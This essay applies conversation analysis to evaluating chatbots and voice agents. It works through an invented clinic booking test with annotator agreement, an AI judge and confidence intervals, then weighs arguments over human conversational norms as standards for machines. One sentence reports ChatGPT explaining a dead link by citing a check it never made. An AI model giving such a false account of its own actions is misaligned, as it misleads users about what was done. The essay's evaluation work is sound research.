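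Liesenfeld and Dingemanse sketch their first probes for repair and for tellings (stories and similar extended reports), which are both common between people and difficult for dialogue systems. An invented probe for a telling might begin with the tester writing, "You'll never guess what happened at the surgery today." The chatbot should invite the story, as a friend would by saying "What?", and not offer advice on making a complaint before hearing it. The tester would then tell the story in two or three messages and check whether the final response suits it, since funny and upsetting stories call for different reactions. For repair, the tester could wait until the chatbot mentions somebody by surname, then write "Who?" in one run and "Huh?" in another. The chatbot should identify the person after "Who?" and rephrase its whole message after "Huh?"

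A probe specifies the tester's move but not the system's response. People can perform the same action in many ways, so scoring responses against a list of model answers would penalise good replies that nobody had thought of. The drawback is that somebody has to judge each response.

*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 4,691 items for full-duplex voice models, gives evidence that the later turns matter. It draws on research into how language learners take part in conversation, and it scores every action first on whether the model did the right thing at the time, then on whether what it did afterwards was consistent with that. In some items, the user says something during the model's turn that calls for a simpler explanation. On average, the models correctly kept talking 89 per cent of the time, so a test that stopped at the first stage would have rated them highly.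 But they simplified the explanation in only 6 per cent of those cases.

### A worked test: choosing a practice and finding human cases

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its voice agent can help a patient who didn't catch the day of an appointment. The agent offers "Thursday the ninth at ten with Dr Shah", and the patient says, "Sorry, what day?" She has asked only for the day, so the agent should supply it. This test and its results are invented.

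The first danger is that the same words can serve a different purpose. In an emergency call that Albert and colleagues reproduce, the caller reports children throwing knives at a house and the call-taker says "Knives?!" The call-taker has apparently heard the word correctly and is reacting to it. Similarly, a patient who has already explained that she works on Thursdays may say "Sorry, what day?" as a protest, and an agent that just repeats "Thursday" will annoy her. The clinic therefore limits the test to cases where the patient hasn't already ruled out the day.

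Next the clinic needs recordings of human receptionists in the same situation, which take time to collect. If patients asked for repair as often as people do in informal conversation, about once every 1.4 minutes, and one in 50 of those requests was about the day, the clinic would need 70 hours of calls to find 60 cases. The real number could be much higher or lower, because people talk differently to a receptionist than to their friends.

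A search of transcripts for "what day" would find only some of these cases, so the clinic needs somebody to listen to the calls. A patient can ask the same thing by saying "Thursday?" with rising pitch, which looks the same as a confirmation in a transcript without pitch marks. *Mm, Wat?* (2025) combined words and prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech) to detect repair requests in Dutch, because a program that uses only text may miss some of them.

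Cases taken from conversations between people may also overstate how often patients will ask an agent to clarify something. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people initiated repair less often through a text interface, and less often still when they knew that a program had produced the words. Patients who don't catch the day may therefore say nothing and turn up on the wrong one. The test can't count these patients, because it only measures how well the agent answers those who ask.

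### Writing the probes and the outcome categories

An agent could do well on "Sorry, what day?" simply by repeating its last message whenever it heard the word "sorry". To detect this, the clinic writes 100 appointment scenes and uses each of them in four versions, which differ only in what the patient says after the offer:

| The patient says | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| "Sorry, what day?" | Give the day |
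| "Sorry, what time?" | Give the time |
| "Sorry, I can't do that day." | Offer another day |
| "What day does the pharmacy close early?" | Answer the new question |

The last two versions share words with the first but don't call for repair. The intact recordings behind the EAR score serve a similar purpose, as do the items in *DuplexAct* where the model should stay silent. Without such items, an agent can score well by always doing the same thing. For example, an agent that never speaks gets a perfect turn-over rate for pauses.

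The result would also depend too much on one wording if every patient said the same words. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out this weakness, known as mono-operation bias, in studies that measure each quality with a single question. The clinic therefore takes several wordings of each request from its human cases and has different people speak them.

Real patients also have something at stake that actors don't. Albert and colleagues describe a comparison of genuine callers to a vet's surgery with mystery shoppers, who pretend to be customers to check the service. Pet owners answered the receptionist's questions about their animals fluently, while the shoppers tended to delay or hesitate. If an actor is slow to say "Sorry, what day?", the agent might treat the offer as accepted and move on. With patients' consent, the clinic could play their recorded words to the agent.

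The words still have to come at the right moment, which is difficult because the agent won't phrase its offer the same way each time. Dong and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having a language model follow the tested system's speech and decide once a second whether to play a prerecorded line, so a line could come almost a second late. The clinic should record the actual delay on every probe and discard those where the patient comes in much later than real patients do.

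The clinic then sorts the replies to "Sorry, what day?" into three categories:

- Day only: the agent gives the day, with or without the date.
- Whole offer: the agent repeats the time and the doctor's name as well as the day.
- No day: the agent does anything else, such as apologising and giving the time.

Duplex's answer with the day and the date belongs in the first category. It is harder to decide whether repeating the whole offer counts as a failure. An evaluator who decided this by taste would be grading the agent on a preference for short replies, so the human cases are a better guide. If patients accept or decline as readily after a full repeat as after the day alone, they are treating both as adequate answers. Suppose the clinic finds this and counts both as successes.

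The patient completes the sequence by saying "That's fine", and a program then checks which day the agent entered in the diary. If the agent said "Thursday" but booked Friday, the repair has failed.

### Checking the annotators and the AI judge

Two annotators listen to all 100 replies to "Sorry, what day?" without discussing them. The table shows how often they chose each combination of categories:

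| | Second: day only | Second: whole offer | Second: no day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: day only | 52 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| First: whole offer | 8 | 15 | 2 | 25 |
| First: no day | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on the 80 replies along the diagonal. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Each of them put 60 per cent of replies in the first category, for example, so they would both choose it for 36 per cent of replies even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa allows for this chance agreement:

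```
observed agreement = (52 + 15 + 13) / 100                    = 0.80
chance agreement   = 0.60×0.60 + 0.25×0.25 + 0.15×0.15       = 0.445
kappa              = (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445)            = 0.64
```

Most of the disagreement is about whether a reply gave only the day or the whole offer. The clinic counts both as success, so it can merge them. The annotators then agree on 96 replies, chance agreement rises to 0.745, and kappa is 0.84. The clinic can rely on the merged result more than on any claim about how concise the agent is. It should report the figures from before and after merging, because an evaluator who tries several groupings and publishes only the best will exaggerate the agreement.

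The clinic also has to decide in advance what to do with the four replies still in dispute. Lachenmaier and colleagues, whose two annotators reached a kappa of 0.786 on 100 answers, rechecked each disagreement for a cue that one annotator had missed. If they found none, they recorded that the model hadn't mentioned the trouble. This rule is sensible, but it can only lower the number of replies counted as mentioning the trouble. The clinic has a third person decide and ends up with 85 successes and 15 failures.

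A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake. They may also be more lenient towards a human voice. Giving them transcripts would hide whether the speaker was human, but it would also remove the pitch and timing that may be needed to understand the reply. One compromise is to have them label the transcripts first and then listen, and to examine the cases where listening changed their labels.

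Testing every new version of the agent this way would be slow, so the clinic tries an AI judge, which may be unreliable. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026) asked language models to annotate repair in two collections of recorded conversation. The models' labels agreed only weakly with people's, especially about whether somebody had signalled trouble. The models relied on wording more than on context, and gave plausible but misleading explanations for their labels.

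The clinic's judge has an easier task, because the tester has planted the trouble and the judge need only decide whether the reply resolves it. Its verdicts on the same 100 replies look good at first:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: success | 83 | 2 | 85 |
| People: failure | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The judge is right about 92 of the 100 replies, but it misses 6 of the 15 failures. Kappa, at 0.65, reflects this problem better than the 92 per cent does. Replies such as "Sorry about that! It's at ten with Dr Shah" would explain the errors, because they are worded like a repair but leave out the day. The clinic could have the judge write down the day given in the reply before its verdict, then compare that with the correct day automatically. The clinic would have to test the new version on replies it hadn't used to find the fault.

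The judge needs checking as well as the test items. In *DuplexAct*, 20 people reviewed a tenth of the items, and their majority verdict matched the label for the expected action 97.9 per cent of the time. That supports the item labels, but GPT-5.4's judgements of whether the models followed through need their own comparison with people.

### Reporting the results

With only 100 probes in each version, chance alone can move a success rate by several points. The clinic therefore reports a 95 per cent confidence interval for each one. The Wilson formula is a good choice because it still works when a rate is close to 0 or 1:

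```
( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),   with z = 1.96

for p = 0.85 and n = 100:   0.77 to 0.91
```

Here p is the observed rate and n the number of cases. The clinic applies the formula to the agent and to 60 human cases for each version:

| The patient says | Outcome counted | Agent | Receptionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, what day?" | Gives the day | 85% (77–91) | 95% (86–98) |
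| "Sorry, what time?" | Gives the time | 88% (80–93) | 97% (89–99) |
| "Sorry, I can't do that day." | Wrongly repeats the offer | 22% (15–31) | 2% (0–9) |
| "What day does the pharmacy close early?" | Wrongly gives the appointment day | 9% (5–16) | 0% (0–6) |

The agent's 85 per cent is ten points below the receptionists' rate, but the interval for the difference runs from about zero to 19, so the clinic can't be confident that the agent is worse at this repair. The third row shows a clearer problem. When patients turn down the day they are offered, the agent repeats the offer more than a fifth of the time, which receptionists hardly ever do. It seems to be reacting partly to the word "sorry". Without the probes where no repair was due, the clinic would have missed this problem and worked on the repair instead.

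The diary check showed that 80 of the 85 patients who were given the day got a booking for it. That is 94 per cent of those 85, but a patient who asks the question has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with the right booking. The choice of denominator matters most when few cases pass the first stage. In *DuplexAct*, GPT-Realtime-2.1 gave a suitable backchannel in 0.2 per cent of the items that called for one, and followed through in 100 per cent of those. The published percentages fit a set of 400 items, so the 100 per cent almost certainly comes from a single case, for which the Wilson interval runs from 21 to 100 per cent.

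These intervals cover only chance variation. They assume that the 100 scenes are independent, so running 20 scenes five times each would make the results look more precise than they are. The comparison with people is also weaker because the receptionists were answering real patients, while the agent was answering probes. The clinic can put some of the same probes to receptionists who have agreed to take part and see whether their rates change. The intervals also can't establish whether a receptionist's success rate is the right standard for a machine.

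## Can a descriptive science set standards for machines?

The clinic treated its receptionists' success rate as a standard for its voice agent. Many conversation analysts would object, because they describe how people talk rather than judge it. Others doubt that a program can follow conversational norms at all, or that human talk is a sensible model for a machine.

### Describing and grading

Garfinkel wanted ethnomethodologists to be "indifferent", meaning that they should study how people do things without judging or improving them. Stokoe, Albert and Pearl compare a conversation to a pebble on a beach. Geologists can explain why pebbles differ, but there are no good or bad pebbles. Their case against ranking systems by how "conversational" they are runs roughly as follows:

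1. The practices of turn-taking, repair and so on underlie all conversation, including toxic and confused conversation.
2. People who ramble or misunderstand are therefore still conversing, and haven't used those practices wrongly.
3. A scale from less to more conversational would rank something that has no degrees.

They call such a ranking a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used this term for errors like seeing all the colleges of Oxford and then asking where the university is.

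Stokoe and colleagues give the example of a technology founder's summary of the finding by Laban and colleagues that language models get lost in long conversations. The founder listed premature assumptions and wordy answers among the models' failings, but Stokoe and colleagues found both in sales calls between people, and nobody would say that those people weren't conversing. Reeves (2019), in *Conversation considered harmful?*, similarly questions "conversational" as a goal for designers, because the word's meaning is unclear.

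This is a good argument against scoring machines on how conversational they are, but it doesn't weaken the original finding, because Laban and colleagues counted correct answers. People get sums wrong too, but that doesn't make a chatbot's wrong sum acceptable.

Stokoe and colleagues want to keep evaluation. They propose using Schegloff's generic orders, such as turn-taking and repair, as the criteria, because these stay the same while the technology changes. They would add how people show who has the right to know what.

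As it stands, this proposal is still partly open to their own objection. If nobody can use the practices wrongly, an evaluator can't use them to tell good use from bad. A caller who abuses a receptionist may take turns and repair misunderstandings well. An evaluator can use the generic orders to decide where to look and to check whether a system can do something at all, such as recognise a pre-sequence, but not to judge which outcome is better.

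The clinic's standard comes from the purpose of the call, which is to get patients to turn up on the right day. Conversation analysts can supply the fact that someone who says "Sorry, what day?" needs the day and will usually go on once she has it. An agent that fails to give it is therefore bad at booking appointments. Someone who wanted to waste telemarketers' time would grade the same reply differently and would rate Lenny highly.

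The people in the conversation also judge each other, and an analyst can report their judgments without sharing them. *Evaluative Categories of Action and Identity in Non-Evaluative Human Studies Research* defends such disinterested description, using studies of suicide verdicts and of schizophrenia. Similarly, an evaluator can report that callers objected to the agent's reply in 30 of 100 calls. But a caller may also object when the agent rightly refuses to reveal another patient's appointment, so the number of objections doesn't by itself show how well the agent performed.

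Language testers already use CA to grade people. Roever and Kasper (2018) propose in *Speaking in turns and sequences* that speaking tests should measure interactional competence, which includes managing turns, sequences and repair. Burch and Kley propose in *Assessing Interactional Competence* that examiners should also rate how well two candidates show that they understand each other. The purpose of these tests, to find out whether somebody can get by in a language, didn't come from CA. A practical problem with them is that two people produce every conversation, so a candidate who seems confused may be coping well with an examiner's unclear question. An agent that does badly on a clumsy probe deserves the same benefit of the doubt.

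### Rules that people can break

Button (1990), in *Going up a blind alley*, attacked the idea of building programs from the findings of CA. Chapman (1992), in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules*, sets out the contrast on which the argument depends:

| | Rules of a program | Rules of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Does whoever follows the rules contain a statement of them? | Yes | Usually not |
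| Do the rules cause the behaviour? | Yes | No |
| Is it possible to break them? | No | Yes, and they still apply |
| What kind of force do they have? | That of a mathematical law | That of a social norm |

Chapman's example is the rule that you shake hands with someone you have just met. You can refuse, but the rule still applies, because the other person can reasonably think you rude. Button concluded that a programmed version of such a rule is no longer the same rule, and that a computer could produce at best a "simulacrum" of conversation. He also argued that the rules are incomplete. The turn-taking rules cover what may happen at a TRP but not how to recognise one, which people have to work out each time.

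A system from the same period shows what worried him. David Frohlich and Paul Luff's Advice System answered questions about British welfare benefits, and its designers had programmed it with rules from CA about which kinds of turn could follow which. One rule was that a question ends the speaker's turn. Hirst (1991) points out in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?* that this ruled out "Can I get disability benefits? I broke my arm at work last week." Users also had to go through an official closing before they could leave, although a button labelled "I HAVE TO GO" shortened it.

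Hirst replied to Button that a program could store conversational rules as data and decide when to use them. Chapman thought this only moved the problem, because the program still couldn't break the rules it used to decide. Chapman took a better answer from computer networks. On an Ethernet network, only one machine may transmit at a time. No machine contains this rule, and none could enforce it, since it can't predict when another will start. When two transmit at once, they detect the collision and send their messages again. The rule describes the interaction, and it still applies when the machines break it. It lacks only the force of a social norm, which Chapman considered the hard part.

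Fordham and Gilbert (1995), in *On the nature of rules and conversation*, added that Button's idea of computation was too narrow, because the "micro-rules" of a neural network are nothing like the rules of a grammar. Language models have made this reply much stronger. Their developers don't give them a rule for recognising TRPs, yet Umair and de Ruiter could locate many TRPs from the ways a small model continued a sentence. A model's calculations cause its output, and processes in the brain presumably cause human speech, but the causes aren't rules of conversation in either case. Models can break the norms, as Moshi did whenever it talked over its users.

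In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) warn against assuming that a language is a complete thing that data can capture. Their warning is a good reason not to infer from fluent text that a model has learned everything people do when they talk. But it doesn't make Button's argument about rules succeed, because a model could learn a particular practice well from incomplete data.

Chapman suggests some modest signs that a system is subject to norms. It can account for what it did, and when there is trouble it works with the other party to find the source, decide whose problem it is and fix it. Chatbots have a mixed record here. ChatGPT, for example, explained a dead link by referring to a check it had never made. An evaluator can also check whether an agent that talks over a patient gives her the turn back, and whether it returns to its own question after she responds with one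 of hers.

A follower of Button could still call this mere simulation, as sceptics do with chatbots' apologies. But Button was criticising people who build programs out of conversational rules. The clinic uses CA to work out what patients are doing and to check the agent's replies, and it could do both however the agent worked.

### What ethnomethodologists stand to lose

Some ethnomethodologists worry more about their own discipline than about the machines. *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (Reeves, 2022) takes up Lawrence Wieder's 1993 argument that two research programmes may have such different basic ideas that they can't usefully exchange findings. Ethnomethodologists study understanding as something people achieve together, while AI researchers mostly look for it inside the system. This difference is easy to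 miss because the two fields use the same words. Engineers give "learning" or "recognition" a technical meaning, but people slip back into the everyday meaning when they discuss the results.

Engineers also differ from analysts in asking how things ought to be, so they value a study for the design ideas they can take from it. Reeves fears that analysts who offer their work as a service will start choosing questions to suit technologists, especially as technologists have far more money. His precedent is the reception of Suchman's study of the photocopier. Textbooks on human-computer interaction turned her critique into "situated action theory", another theory for designers to borrow, and many readers mistook the study for ethnography.

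The TRP changed in a similar way when Jiang and colleagues used it in TurnBench. Sacks and colleagues had described a place where several things could properly happen, but a benchmark needs one right answer for each silence.

Reeves writes from experience and says he has no good answers, so his essay is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the two sides can't work together. What ethnomethodology loses also doesn't necessarily make evaluation worse. An engineer and an ethnomethodologist can agree that the agent said "Thursday" and booked Friday, even if they disagree about what understanding is.

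One of the dangers does affect evaluators directly, because a set of ready-made categories hides whatever doesn't fit it. In his paper on the Amazon Echo, Reeves calls such a set a "deterministic grid", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Aaron Cicourel. A test built from the known forms of repair would have missed the card players who whispered and held up fingers so that ChatGPT wouldn't hear them. To avoid this, an evaluator can have an analyst study some fresh recordings without any categories before revising the test.

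Reeves would also like ethnomethodologists to study AI research itself. He and two colleagues studied experiments in which a hidden person operated a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. A similar study of how annotators decide whether a reply counts as repair would be proper ethnomethodology and also useful to the people who run the tests.

### Sounding human and being easy to correct

Although the generic orders come from human talk, the system that talks most like a person does not necessarily deserve the highest marks. *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2025) reports three ways in which language models fail to sound human. They mimic the other person too much, use small filler words badly, and open and close conversations unnaturally. A test of human likeness would count all three as faults, but a patient who wants an appointment loses nothing if the agent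 never says "um". Too much mimicry could matter more, because she may take the repetition of her own words as a sign that the agent has understood them.

Imitating human conversation can do damage when a system needs to repair a misunderstanding. Hirst describes an experiment by Pirkko Raudaskoski with a telephone message service that had several humanlike ways of asking for repair. The experimenter typed in what callers said and read out the system's replies. One caller wanted to leave a message for Eve. When the system asked what she wanted to do, she took this as a cue to give the message and asked it to say that Judy was at home. The system asked, "Do what?" and she repeated, "Judy is at home." The system then told her to choose between leaving messages and listening to them. Although it had understood nothing, she assumed that it had finished with the message for Eve and started on one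 for Fred.

A person who says "Do what?" has usually understood everything except the action. The caller assumed so and repaired the wrong thing. Raudaskoski concluded that a computer shouldn't copy people's ways of asking, but should show exactly where the misunderstanding is. Hirst makes a similar point about a plain "What?" In a 1976 experiment, people responded to it by repeating their sentence or simplifying its grammar, which is little help to a computer that can't interpret the sentence. Current models would easily take a message for Eve, but they too can produce "Do what?" because it is a likely thing to say, without having located any trouble.

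Whether a system sounds human and whether people can catch its mistakes are therefore separate matters, as some invented endings to a booking call show:

| | Easy to notice and fix a wrong day | Hard to notice or fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds human | "So that's Thursday the ninth, yeah?" | "Lovely, you're all set!" |
| Doesn't sound human | "Day: Thursday. Date: 9. Say 'change' to correct." | "Booking complete. Goodbye." |

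An evaluator can measure the difference by planting mistakes. The clinic could have its agent deliberately get the day wrong in practice calls with volunteers, and count how many of them correct it before hanging up. If 90 out of 100 correct it after the stilted read-back and 40 out of 100 after "you're all set", the stilted version is better for catching mistakes, even if most people prefer the other voice.

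Human conversation still matters to such a test, because users bring their habits to the machine. The people who met the robot Furhat answered its question at the first TRP, although its script continued with another question. Findings about people are therefore more useful as predictions of how users will interpret a machine's behaviour than as targets for the machine. A two-second delay is a fault if patients hear it as reluctance and only a nuisance if they learn to ignore it, whether or not receptionists are quicker.

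### Typed chat, other languages and small collections

Most of what conversation analysts know comes from speech, and not all speech works the same way. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, urges researchers to explore the variety of "speech-exchange systems", such as debate and ordinary conversation, which differ in how people organise turns, sequences and repair. Typing to a chatbot may well be another such system, so an evaluator has to check that each finding holds there before relying on it.

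Findings about timing are the least likely to carry over. Hirst observed in 1991 that a computer user ended a turn by pressing the return key and that neither side could interrupt, which is still largely true of text chatbots. But typed chat still has timing problems. A patient might send "I need to change my appointment", then "it's the one on Thursday", then "any day next week is fine". If the chatbot replies at length to the first message, it makes much the same mistake as a voice agent that speaks during a pause.

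Adjacency pairs and repair should carry over better, since people still expect an answer to a typed question and a typed message can still be unclear. But the rates of both will probably differ, as Corti and Gillespie's experiment with a text interface suggests.

Researchers once disagreed about whether the turn-taking model held across languages and cultures. Hirst quotes the sociologist Deirdre Boden, who thought it did. The linguist Stephen Levinson had cited a claim that it didn't hold in Burundi, as evidence that the model wasn't trivial. The later comparisons of ten languages for timing and twelve for repair favour Boden's view of the basic mechanisms, but they don't support a universal pass mark, because average gaps between turns varied so much between languages. Both comparisons used informal talk, so they are a weaker guide to calls to a clinic in any language.

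Even within one language, it is hard to establish how often people use a practice. A few clear cases can show that the practice exists, but calculating a rate also requires counting the occasions when people could have used it and didn't. Albert and colleagues had five complete Duplex calls. If the system had done something correctly in all five, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 57 to 100 per cent, assuming the calls were typical. A small collection can therefore justify including an item in a test but is not enough to set the pass mark.

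### Do the measures predict anything people care about?

If better repair led to better results, an evaluator could defend a repair score without claiming that CA ranks conversations. The most direct evidence comes from medicine and covers only conversations between people. *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* (McCabe and Healey, 2018) describes a study of psychiatrists and patients with schizophrenia or related conditions. Patients who more often corrected the psychiatrist or asked for clarification were more likely to be keeping to their treatment six months later. This held after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were, how long the consultation lasted and how much the patients spoke. But, as McCabe and Healey acknowledge, patients who are committed to their treatment may be more likely to speak up.

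The other study was a randomised trial with 21 psychiatrists and 97 patients. Half the psychiatrists, roughly, received training in how to understand and talk about psychotic experiences. The researchers counted how often they repaired their own talk, as in "How have things been, I mean, I know your day revolved around your mother". They treated this as a sign of effort to be understood, and didn't mention self-repair in the training. They report that trained psychiatrists used 44 per cent more of it than the others, but the averages are less impressive:

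| Self-repairs per 1,000 words | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained psychiatrists | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Untrained psychiatrists | 25.0 | 22.2 |

The trained group didn't self-repair more than before. The 44 per cent matches the gap between the groups at the end, about three-quarters of which already existed at the start. Adjusted for the starting difference, the effect was 6.4 self-repairs per 1,000 words (confidence interval 1.5 to 11.3). Patients and psychiatrists in the trained group also rated their relationship about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Since the training covered much besides clear speech, the trial can't show that self-repair improved the relationship.

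More repair isn't always better. *Conversational repair in individuals with Alzheimer disease* compares repairs by people with the disease and by healthy speakers. The people with Alzheimer's made more repairs, but only 83 were adequate, while all 92 of the healthy speakers' repairs were. Ranking speakers by their number of repairs would wrongly put the people with Alzheimer's ahead.

There is less evidence about machines. The timing scores in TACT agreed fairly well with people's ratings of the same behaviour, but those ratings don't measure outcomes. The experiments by Laban and colleagues come closer to showing an effect on task success, since models that answered before they had the whole instruction often built on their own mistakes. There seems to be no study that measures repair and then follows users to see whether it predicts later trust or harm. Trust is also an awkward goal, because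 an agent that handles misunderstandings well may persuade patients to believe it when it is wrong. An evaluator should therefore check whether people trust the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong.

The clinic could fill part of this gap by randomly assigning callers to two versions of its agent, one of which reads back the day and waits for a yes. It would then count the patients who miss their appointments. Suppose it hopes to cut that share from 10 to 7 per cent, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

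```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10×0.90 + 0.07×0.93) / (0.10 − 0.07)²  ≈  1,350 calls per version
```

That is far more than a conversation analyst would transcribe, but a busy agent could handle as many in a few weeks, and the diary already records who turned up. Serious harm is harder to study this way. If one caller in 10,000 takes the wrong dose because the agent misheard a number, even a trial this large would probably include no such case. To study errors that rare, the clinic has to deliberately introduce the misunderstanding and see whether anyone catches it.
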